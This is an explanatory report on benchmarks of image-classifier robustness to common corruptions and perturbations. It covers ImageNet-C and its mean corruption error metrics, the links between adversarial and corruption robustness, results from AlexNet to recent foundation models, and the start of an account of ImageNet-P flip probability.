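# Benchmarks of Robustness to Common Image Corruptions and Perturbations, from Image Classifiers to Image-Text Models

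## Distribution shift, corruption and adversarial attack

Corruption benchmarks measure how much worse a computer-vision model performs when noise, blur, fog, heavy compression or a similar defect is added to photographs it did not see in training. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) established the standard form of this test with two datasets, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. Later authors extended the method to models that handle text as well as images, and added typing errors and rewording to the list of defects.

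An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, and training adjusts their internal numbers until they label a large set of example images well. Most of the examples come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs first published in 2009. The version in common use has 1,000 classes and sets aside 50 images per class for validation, on which researchers usually test. A classifier ranks the classes from most to least likely. Its top-1 error is the share of test images for which the correct class isn't ranked first, and its top-5 error is the share for which the correct class isn't in the first five. On clean ImageNet photographs, AlexNet, a network from 2012, has a top-1 error of 43.5%, and the later ResNet-50 has a top-1 error of 23.9%.

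An image-text model processes images together with text. Examples include models that write captions, models that generate images from descriptions, and CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. A vision-language model (VLM) is an image-text model that gives written answers to questions about an image.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. In covariate shift, the probability $p(x)$ of encountering an image $x$ changes, but the probability $p(y \mid x)$ that $y$ is its correct label does not. For example, fog alters nearly every pixel in a photograph of a truck, but the correct label is still "truck". Corruption benchmarks assume this kind of shift, so they can reuse the labels of the clean photographs.

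Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) point out in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* that ImageNet's pictures come from a photo-sharing site, where people post the shots that came out well. A badly blurred photograph is therefore out-of-distribution (OOD) for a network trained only on ImageNet, because such pictures are absent or very rare in its training data. The same photograph is not OOD if the network has also trained on blurred pictures.

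### Fragility studies before 2019

Speech researchers were testing on noisy recordings long before vision researchers had a standard way to test on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite the noisy test sets that Hirsch and Pearce released in 2000 and Hirsch in 2007, and note that speech researchers worry more about street noise, chatter and wind than about sound designed to deceive a recogniser. They also report that Hosseini and colleagues (2017) caused Google's commercial image-labelling service to fail by adding impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with wrong values.

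*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) tested volunteers and three ImageNet-trained networks on sorting pictures into 16 everyday categories. The volunteers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. On noise-free pictures, the network VGG-16 was right 89.9% of the time and people 80.5%. Moderate random pixel noise reduced VGG-16's accuracy to 44.0% and people's only to 75.1%. Under heavy noise, two of the networks classified almost every picture as a bottle. People fell to chance when contrast was cut to 1% of normal, so the assumption that a corrupted picture keeps its label has a limit, although VGG-16 still scored 17.5%, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

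Networks may do worse than people on noisy or blurred images because they weren't trained on them. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, tested this on images of ten dog breeds. They trained three networks further on noisy or blurred images, and people still did much better on both. Their training set held only 250 photographs, however, so the result applies to lightly retrained networks. Vasiljevic and colleagues used all of ImageNet and got better results. Strong defocus blur cut VGG-16's top-5 accuracy from 90.9% to 61.0%. Three passes of further training on a mix of sharp and defocused images raised it to 87.0%, while accuracy on sharp images fell by 0.3 points.

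Networks trained on distorted images can still fail on distortions that the training left out. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks from scratch on one distortion at a time. The networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on. Yet a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored at chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, though the two look much alike to people. (Hendrycks and Dietterich credit this finding to the 2017 paper, but that paper left the question to later work.) Dodge and Karam also cite another study of their own, in which networks fine-tuned on one distortion did not easily cope with others.

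Training on one distortion sometimes helps with another. In the blur experiments, training on defocus raised accuracy under simulated camera shake from 69.0% to 80.8%, but lowered it under straight-line motion blur from 83.3% to 80.7%. Training on camera shake improved accuracy under both defocus and motion blur. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, found that a network trained with Gaussian noise (random amounts drawn from a bell curve) kept 98% of its clean accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise, compared with 79% for an ordinary network. Their noise seems to have been mild, since even the ordinary network kept most of its accuracy, and this may partly explain the contrast with the chance-level result. Even so, a good score on a distortion used in training is a poor guide to how well a network will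 handle other distortions.

### Three definitions, and natural shift

Hendrycks and Dietterich begin with a classifier $f$, a distribution $D$ of images $x$ with their right labels $y$, and a set $C$ of corruption functions, each of which turns a clean image into a spoiled one. Corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big].$$

Corruption robustness is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under each corruption, averaged over the corruptions. The average depends on how the corruptions are weighted. A model that gets 60% of foggy pictures right and 40% of noisy ones scores 50% if fog and noise count equally. If fog is three times as common as noise where the model will be used, the score is $0.75 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 40 = 55\%$. By definition, the weights should approximate real-world frequency, but ImageNet-C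 counts each of its corruption types equally.

Perturbation robustness concerns small changes, from a set $\mathcal{E}$, and asks whether the answer stays the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim \mathcal{E}}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\big)\big].$$

Perturbation robustness measures whether a model's prediction agrees with its own earlier prediction, without using the correct label $y$. A nearly useless classifier that labeled every image a bottle, clean or altered, would therefore have perfect perturbation robustness.

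Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is a list of amounts to add to the pixel values, $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size under some measure (such as its ordinary length or the largest change to any single value), and $b$ is a small upper limit on that size. As written, the formula adds the same $\delta$ to every image and uses the one that lowers accuracy most. Attackers normally compute a separate $\delta$ for each image, which gives a lower score. Suppose a model labels four images correctly, and an attacker has two possible changes, one that spoils only the first image and one that spoils only the second. The formula as written gives 75%, and the image-by-image version gives 50%. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues,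 2019) uses the image-by-image version. It calls the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong the error set, and measures the share of clean images that lie farther than some distance $\epsilon$ from it.

Robustness to natural distribution shift is measured as accuracy on new, unedited photographs whose distribution $D'$ differs from $D$, $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D'}(f(x)=y)$. No algorithm produces these photographs from the old ones, so the same scene cannot be compared before and after the shift, and the subjects, camera angles and mix of classes may all change together. In a small example from an appendix by Hendrycks and Dietterich, classifiers that had learned broad classes such as "bird" did noticeably worse on photographs of subtypes missing from their training data.

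### Borderline cases

It is tempting to think of an adversarial change as a small one and of noise as a large one. A calculation by Ford and colleagues shows what really separates them. Take a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and an image at distance $d$ from that boundary. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the $n$ pixel values. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part also has standard deviation $\sigma$, however large $n$ is. The error rate is therefore $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and turning this round gives

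$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is $0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23$ from the clean image. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images, has $n = 3{,}072$ pixel values, so a typical noisy copy is $\sigma\sqrt{n} \approx 5.54$ from the clean image, more than twenty times as far away.

Shrinking the noise until its typical length is also 0.23 reduces the standard deviation of its component toward the boundary to only about 0.004, which puts the boundary about 55 standard deviations away. Random noise of that size practically never causes an error, while a change of the same size aimed straight at the boundary is enough to reach it. The difference is that the aimed change is chosen using the model. Random noise can also serve as an attack if the model is used to select it. If each draw of the original, stronger noise has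 a 1% chance of fooling the model on a given image, a tester who makes 100 draws and keeps any that succeed has a 63% chance of finding one ($1 - 0.99^{100}$), but is no longer measuring the average error.

Shifting the whole picture by one pixel, as ImageNet-P does frame by frame, can break the budget $b$ even though no viewer would notice the change. On a pattern of black and white stripes one pixel wide, for example, every pixel flips to its opposite. By the definitions above, the shift is a common perturbation, because it is the same for every image and every model. It becomes an attack if someone tries many shifts on each picture and keeps whichever one makes the model fail. Laugros and colleagues point to newer definitions of adversarial examples that include small translations and rotations.

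Worst-case performance can also be measured over a fixed list of corruptions. ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types at five strengths, 75 corruptions in all, chosen without reference to the model under test. One could report the single corruption on which a model does worst. An Inception v3 network that Ford and colleagues tested averaged 45.0% accuracy over the eleven corruption types in their overall score, but 9.7% on the most severe loss of contrast. A stricter test would count an image as correct only if the model classifies all 75 versions of it correctly. A model with 90% average accuracy could then score anything from 90%, if the same tenth of the images fails every time, down to zero, if every image fails at least once. Average accuracy therefore cannot replace this stricter test, which works like an adversarial attack except that the attacker chooses from 75 corruptions rather than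 from all perturbations within a small size limit.

### Whether defences against attack help with corruptions

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which repeatedly computes attacks against the network as it learns and adds the attacked images to the training data. Laugros and colleagues asked whether this also helps with everyday image defects. They trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, and scored each network by dividing its accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on clean ones, so that 1 means no loss. They called their ten alterations "common perturbations", but some are strong and the score counts correct predictions rather than unchanged ones, so in this report's terms they measured corruption robustness. They tried four attacks in training, including FGSM, which shifts every pixel by one small step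 in the direction that raises the model's error, and PGD, which takes many smaller steps.

| Training | Gaussian noise | Blur | Contrast loss | Brightness | Translation | Mean of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| With FGSM attacks | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| With PGD attacks | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

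Adversarial training changed the scores a good deal, raising them for noise and blur and lowering them for contrast, brightness and translation. These changes happened to cancel, so the mean did not move. The researchers conclude from the unchanged mean that the two kinds of robustness are independent, but that conclusion fits the individual scores poorly.

Ford and colleagues argue the opposite, starting from the linear formula. Because real networks are not linear, they tested the formula on trained networks, measuring for each image the noise level that produces 1% errors and the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images fell close to the linear prediction. On this view, adversarial examples need no special explanation, because a model that errs on one noisy copy in a hundred should be expected to have an error very near the clean image. Moving that error farther away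 requires a much lower error rate in noise. In the worked example, doubling the distance from 0.23 to about 0.47 would require a rate below two in a million.

They add a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If the error rate in noise is $\mu$ (and below one half), the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. This holds for any shape of error set, and so for any network. The theorem covers only noisy images, so for clean images the link between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error rests on the measurements, which are looser. In one CIFAR-10 example, the formula predicted an error at distance 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159.

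On corruptions other than noise, their results look much like those of Laugros and colleagues. Adversarial training lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under the most severe loss of contrast and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the thickest fog, but raised its average over the whole benchmark from 76.3% to 80.9%. Much of the disagreement over the average may depend on which corruptions are included. Eight of the fifteen types in that benchmark are noises or blurs. Laugros and colleagues deliberately included only one noise and one blur among their ten corruptions, reasoning that robustness to one noise or blur largely brings robustness to others of the same kind. If their noise score were counted three times and their blur score four times, as in ImageNet-C, the PGD-trained network would average 0.88 and the ordinary one 0.83, and their main finding would have been that adversarial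 training helps.

The two papers differ on whether training on corruptions protects against adversarial attack. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise gave some protection against small attacks. Laugros and colleagues trained a network on all ten of their alterations at once, which raised its mean score on them from 0.85 to 0.97 but left it as easy to attack as before. Under FGSM it kept 2% of its clean accuracy, the same as the ordinary network. Gaussian noise was only one of the ten alterations, and the attacks were strong enough to hide a modest gain. But there was still no gain when the attacks were built on a different network and were therefore weaker (0.67 against 0.68).

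Ford and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a defence should also test it in noise. They tried several published defences that later attacks had broken, and none had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But this test can produce both false failures and false passes. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits withstands small attacks, apparently by rounding pixels towards black or white, yet its accuracy in Gaussian noise was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence other researchers had already defeated, made a network change its predictions 41% less often on a small-image version of ImageNet-P.

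## ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Laugros et al. and Ford et al. disagreed partly because they averaged over different corruptions. ImageNet-C removes that source of disagreement by giving every researcher the same corrupted photographs and the same formula for the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that a fixed test would also stop researchers from changing the criteria for success or reporting only the corruptions their own method handled well.

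### Building the test images

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruption types, each at five severity levels, to the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. This gives 750,000 images per level and 3,750,000 in total, according to *WISE-ATTA* (2026). The weakest versions differ little from the originals, and the strongest can be hard to recognise.

The types fall into four groups. In the noise group, Gaussian noise imitates the grain of photographs taken in poor light, shot noise occurs because light arrives in separate particles, and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, can result from errors in stored or transmitted bits. The blur group imitates an out-of-focus lens, a frosted-glass window, a fast-moving camera, and a camera rushing towards its subject (zoom blur). The weather group contains snow, frost on a lens or window, fog, and changes in daylight. The digital group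 contains changes in contrast, pixelation from enlarging a low-resolution picture, JPEG compression artefacts, and elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich give an everyday cause for most types, but none for elastic transformation.

Gaussian noise is the simplest to generate because its typical size is the same across the image and depends only on the severity level. Shot noise also depends on the brightness of each spot. A sensor that should count 100 particles of light will typically be off by about 10, the square root of 100. At a darker spot that should receive 25 particles, the typical error is 5, which is a larger share of the signal.

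Simulated fog needs a pattern that is smooth over large areas and irregular in detail, which the diamond-square algorithm generates. The algorithm starts with values at the four corners of a square. It sets the centre to their average plus a random amount, fills in the middle of each side from its neighbours in the same way, and repeats the process on the smaller squares with smaller random amounts. Each photograph gets a different random pattern because real fog varies even at the same thickness.

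ImageNet-C stores its corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image in the Gaussian noise set also has slight compression damage. Researchers could instead generate the corruptions during testing, but Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer that they use the stored files so that everyone tests on identical images.

Researchers are not supposed to train or tune their models on the 15 test types, so ImageNet-C has four more, one per group, for checking a method during development. These are speckle noise (stronger where the picture is brighter), Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation.

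Smaller versions of the benchmark reduce the computation needed for experiments. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same 15 corruption types to two sets of photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and have 10,000 test images per type, according to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026). The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and an early draft, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, warned that results on images of this size did not predict robustness on larger ones. A method that has done well only on CIFAR-10-C therefore still needs testing on full-sized photographs.

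Michaelis and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to object detection, in which a model must draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. Their COCO-C is a corrupted version of COCO, a standard detection dataset. The usual score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the names are correct and the boxes are well placed. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, report that Faster R-CNN scores 37.6 on COCO and 17.5 on COCO-C, while the newer YOLOv8s scores 46.1 and 25.5. Both lose about 20 points, so YOLOv8s keeps its lead but still loses nearly half its score.

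### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Let $\bar E_c(f)$ be the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption type $c$, averaged over the five severity levels. The corruption error (CE) divides this by the same average for AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f)=\frac{\bar E_c(f)}{\bar E_c(\text{AlexNet})},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}(f)=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c(f).$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the corruption errors for the 15 types. A lower mCE is better. Papers usually multiply it by 100, so AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by definition. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some types are harder than others. Fog, for instance, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does.

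Relative mCE measures how far the error rises above clean error, written $E_0$:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c(f)=\frac{\bar E_c(f)-E_0(f)}{\bar E_c(\text{AlexNet})-E_0(\text{AlexNet})}.$$

Relative mCE is also the average over the 15 corruption types. The 2019 paper writes both measures with sums over the five severity levels, which give the same ratios as averages. However, its printed formula for the relative measure subtracts clean error only once from each sum of five errors. The published scores fit only a formula that subtracts it at every level, like the one used here.

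Hendrycks and Dietterich give these figures for ResNet-50, along with AlexNet's error averaged over the five levels:

| Corruption type | AlexNet's error (%) | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
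| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |

The 15 corruption errors average 76.9, which differs slightly from the published mCE of 76.7 because of rounding in the table. The relative corruption errors average 105.0, which is the relative mCE. So ResNet-50 makes about three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rises slightly more than AlexNet's from clean to corrupted images.

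The two measures can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Take two invented classifiers and, to keep the sums short, only brightness and fog:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 20% | 40% |
| Error on brightness | 30% | 45% |
| Error on fog | 60% | 65% |
| CE on brightness | 30 / 56.5 = 53.1 | 45 / 56.5 = 79.6 |
| CE on fog | 60 / 81.9 = 73.3 | 65 / 81.9 = 79.4 |
| **mCE** | **63.2** | **79.5** |
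| Relative CE on brightness | 10 / 13.0 = 76.9 | 5 / 13.0 = 38.5 |
| Relative CE on fog | 40 / 38.4 = 104.2 | 25 / 38.4 = 65.1 |
| **Relative mCE** | **90.5** | **51.8** |

A has the better mCE, but B has the better relative mCE. A makes fewer errors on clean, brightened and foggy photographs, so it is the better choice for these conditions. B does well on relative mCE partly because it already misclassified 40% of the clean images and had less accuracy to lose.

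In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every image a bottle is wrong 99.9% of the time, with or without corruption. Its mCE is about 129 (100 is AlexNet's score, not the maximum), but its relative mCE is a perfect zero because its error never rises. Relative mCE is therefore informative only alongside clean error.

### The results of 2019

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks that researchers had developed over several years. All of these had trained on clean ImageNet photographs only:

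| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by nearly a quarter while relative mCE stayed close to 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images, and that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed".

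That conclusion depends on counting losses in percentage points. Multiplying ResNet-50's corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives ResNet-50 an average error of about 61.0% on corrupted images, 37.1 points above its clean error. AlexNet's average error is 78.9%, a rise of 35.4 points. But AlexNet's clean accuracy was only 56.5%, and it retained 37% of that on corrupted images, while ResNet-50 retained 51% of its 76.1%. Laugros and colleagues score robustness as the share of clean accuracy retained, and on that measure ResNet-50 is clearly more robust than AlexNet. The two results are compatible because relative mCE measures how many errors corruption adds, not the share of accuracy a model retains.

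The later networks in the table improved on both measures. DenseNets and ResNeXts combine more of the features they compute along the way. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but had a lower mCE, so clean accuracy alone can't explain its result. Within each family, the larger network did better on all three measures. Shrinking a network did not help. A CondenseNet, which is designed to be small, had a clean error of 26.3% and an mCE of 80.8, and a smaller version had an mCE of 84.6.

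Some changes to the input or training images also lowered ResNet-50's mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich trained ResNet-50 for five more passes on images processed with contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalization (CLAHE), which evens out contrast separately in each part of a picture. This reduced its mCE from 76.7 to 74.5 and its clean error from 23.87% to 23.55%. Training on both ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet reduced mCE to 69.3. The photographs in Stylized ImageNet are repainted in the style of other pictures so that networks rely less on surface texture to identify objects.

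The researchers tried estimating the noise in each picture and removing it with a standard filter, but this raised mCE to 82.1. The filter helped with noisy pictures but slightly blurred the others. A benchmark of noise alone would have shown an improvement, which is a good reason to test on many types of corruption at once. Stability training, which teaches a network to give similar answers for a clean picture and a noisy copy, also raised mCE at every setting tried.

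Small gains in mCE are hard to interpret because two networks of the same design can score differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that another research group's ordinary ResNet-50 scored 80.6, 3.9 points worse than their own. That difference is larger than the 2.2-point gain from CLAHE. Researchers should therefore compare a method with a baseline trained in the same way and with the same code.

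### Published scores in 2025 and 2026

Hendrycks and Dietterich kept a public leaderboard for ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and tested on 224 by 224 pixel images. The best entry combines two kinds of data augmentation and has an mCE of 53.6. Its clean error is 24.2%, slightly higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's, so the improvement is almost entirely on corrupted images.

Yang and colleagues give more recent figures for models trained on ImageNet. Early in training, they identify the filters near a network's input whose output changes least under corruption. They keep the steadiest half and replace the rest with shuffled and flipped copies of those filters. This reduced the mCE of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 72.4. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, which uses stronger data augmentation and better optimisation, already scored 66.5, and their method reduced this to 61.5.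 For ConvNeXt-base, a newer and stronger network, the score fell from 53.6 to 50.7. Clean accuracy dropped by about one point in each case. The modern recipe alone improved ResNet-50's mCE by 10.2 points, more than twice the 4.3-point improvement from the new method on the ordinary network.

Networks trained on other images before ImageNet have much lower scores. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several such models. The researchers trained only a final linear layer on ImageNet's labelled photographs and left the rest of each network unchanged. The table compares five of these models with the ImageNet-trained models of Yang and colleagues.

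| Model | Main training data | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | Unlabelled images | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | Images with text | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million unlabelled images | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| Franca | Unlabelled images | 84.8 | 40.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | ImageNet | 84.0 | 53.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | ImageNet | 80.7 | 66.5 |
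| ResNet-50, ordinary recipe | ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.7 |

DINOv3 had the lowest mCE of the nine models scored in that comparison, although PEcore and SigLIP 2 were more accurate on clean photographs. SigLIP 2 was within 0.2 points of PEcore in clean accuracy, but its mCE was 7.3 points higher. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how models this strong rank by mCE.

DINOv3's score is close to the best that its clean error of 11.6% allows. A classifier with that error rate on both clean and corrupted images would have an mCE of about 15.0. This is higher than 11.6 because the formula divides by AlexNet's errors, which are below 100%. The remaining 4.6 points of DINOv3's mCE correspond to a rise in error of roughly four percentage points from clean to corrupted images, compared with 37 for the ResNet-50 of 2019.

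Differences other than training data may also contribute to the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The DINOv3 comparison used images of 448 or 512 pixels a side, while the ResNet-50 leaderboard requires 224. Its networks are also much larger than ResNet-50. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) reports ImageNet-C scores of 54.3, 42.8 and 31.4 for three sizes of DINOv2, from small to large, while clean accuracy rises only from 81.2% to 86.3%. The smallest DINOv2 does no better than ConvNeXt-base, despite being trained on 142 million images.

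The same paper trained networks of these three sizes on ImageNet's 1.2 million images to imitate larger DINOv2 models. They scored 50.5, 38.6 and 29.9, slightly better than the DINOv2 models of equal size. So a network can reach a low score without training on a huge image collection, if it learns from a network that did. Such collections probably include blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures, in which case some of the test corruptions were not new to models trained on them.

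### Weights, averages and plain accuracy

Dividing by AlexNet's errors changes how much each corruption type counts. AlexNet, a network from 2012, is wrong on 56.5% of brightness images and 92.3% of impulse noise images. If another classifier gets one more brightness image in every hundred right, its mCE falls by 0.12. The same improvement on impulse noise lowers mCE by only 0.07. Brightness therefore counts 1.6 times as much as impulse noise because AlexNet makes fewer errors on it.

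This can change which of two models ranks first. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which uses a different reference network, correctly notes that dividing by a shared reference never changes the order of models on any single corruption. The division can still change the order of their averages. Suppose one classifier has errors of 30% on brightness and 80% on impulse noise, and another has 36% and 73%. The second has the lower average error (54.5% against 55.0%), but the first has the lower mCE on these two types (69.9 against 71.4).

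Relative mCE weights corruption types more unevenly than mCE does, because it divides by the rise in AlexNet's error. That rise is 13.0 points for brightness and 48.8 for impulse noise, so each added point of error on brightness counts nearly four times as much. A single type can therefore have a large effect on the score. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by 17.2 points and SqueezeNet's by about 39.5, which gives SqueezeNet a relative corruption error of 229 on that type. Without JPEG compression, SqueezeNet's relative mCE would be about 110 instead of 117.9.

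The weights have little effect on ResNet-50's scores. Its average error on corrupted images is 77.3% of AlexNet's, close to its mCE of 76.7. Its average rise in error is 105% of AlexNet's, the same as its relative mCE. The weights matter mainly when comparing models with similar scores and for models with one unusual weakness. They are also not the real-world frequencies used in the definition of corruption robustness.

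Scores called mCE are also often calculated differently. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines the measure for any baseline model and any set of corruptions. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses 49 corruption types and its own reference model, and gives the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-30B an mCE of 62.9 on one set of questions about images. ResNeXt-101 has a similar mCE of 62.2 on ImageNet-C, but comparing the two scores would be meaningless because they are based on different tasks, corruptions and reference models.

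A ratio also doesn't show how many errors a model makes. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, divides each model's errors by those of a VGG-16 network, so VGG-16 scores 1.00. Two small networks, ShuffleNet and MnasNet, have clean accuracy above 97% but score 1.55 and 1.85. MnasNet makes nearly twice as many errors as VGG-16 on corrupted characters, but that could mean error rates of 4% for VGG-16 and about 7% for MnasNet, which might be acceptable, or 40% and about 74%.

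Some papers depart from the 2019 definition in other ways. *CORE-STACK+* (2026) describes ImageNet-C as a set of 19 corruptions, which makes the four types intended for development part of the test. It also subtracts clean error from mCE to measure the damage done by corruption. If the mCE is the original one, this subtracts a percentage of images from a ratio. A classifier with 20% error on clean images and under every corruption would have an mCE of about 26, so the subtraction would show a loss of about six points even though corruption had not increased its error.

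Averaging hides differences between corruption types. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP averages 25.7% accuracy over the 15 types of ImageNet-C, with 13.0% on Gaussian noise and 55.0% on brightness. TDA, an add-on that adjusts CLIP's answers during the test, barely changes the average, at 25.8%. But it raised accuracy on pixelated images, such as enlarged thumbnails, from 33.0% to 38.8%, and lowered it on Gaussian noise, which can appear in photographs taken in the dark, from 13.0% to 9.6%.

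Averaging over severity levels also hides how a classifier's errors are distributed across them. A classifier that is wrong on 40% of images at every level has the same corruption error as one that is wrong on 10% at the three mildest levels and 85% at the two strongest. The second is better where corruption is usually light, but it misclassifies most images when corruption is heavy.

Plain average accuracy has the same limitations but is easier to understand. It needs no reference network, it gives errors on every corruption type the same weight, and readers can compare it directly with clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich allowed for something close to it when they wrote that "any baseline will do", since mCE equals the average error if the baseline is wrong on every image. Yang and colleagues use both measures. They compare training methods by plain accuracy on ImageNet-C, reporting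 39.2% for the baseline and 42.7% for their own method, and their mCE figures allow comparison with older work.

The most useful results to publish are clean accuracy and accuracy on each corruption type. Readers can combine these with AlexNet's published errors on each type to calculate mCE, relative mCE or a differently weighted average, but they can't recover the individual accuracies from mCE alone.

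## Stable predictions under small changes

Accuracy, even when reported separately for each corruption type, does not measure how stable a model's predictions are. Two classifiers may each label 80% of a video's frames correctly, with one making all its mistakes in a single stretch and the other switching between right and wrong labels throughout. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P to measure this switching. They argue that erratic predictions undermine users' trust and can misdirect programs that edit an image step by step using a network's output.

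### Perturbation sequences and flips

For each photograph in ImageNet's validation set, ImageNet-P has ten sequences of more than 30 frames, one for each perturbation type. The types are Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt (a slight turn of the viewpoint in three dimensions) and scaling. In most sequences, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the one before. A translation sequence, for example, moves the photograph one pixel to the left with each frame. A noise sequence, however, begins with the clean photograph, and each later frame is that photograph with a little noise added, so the order of the later frames has no meaning.

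Flip probability is how often a classifier's top prediction changes between compared frames. Let $F_i$ be the number of frames in sequence $i$ whose top prediction differs from the prediction for the frame before. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, all made with the same perturbation type, the flip probability is

$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{F_1+F_2+\cdots+F_m}{m(n-1)}.$$

The denominator is the total number of comparisons, $n-1$ per sequence. For noise sequences, $F_i$ is the number of frames whose prediction differs from that for the clean first frame.

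Suppose two classifiers each see the same six frames of a teapot:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | teapot, teapot, jug, teapot, teapot, jug | teapot, teapot, jug, jug, jug, jug |
| Changes from the previous frame | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Differences from the first frame | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Correct predictions | 4 of 6 (67%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

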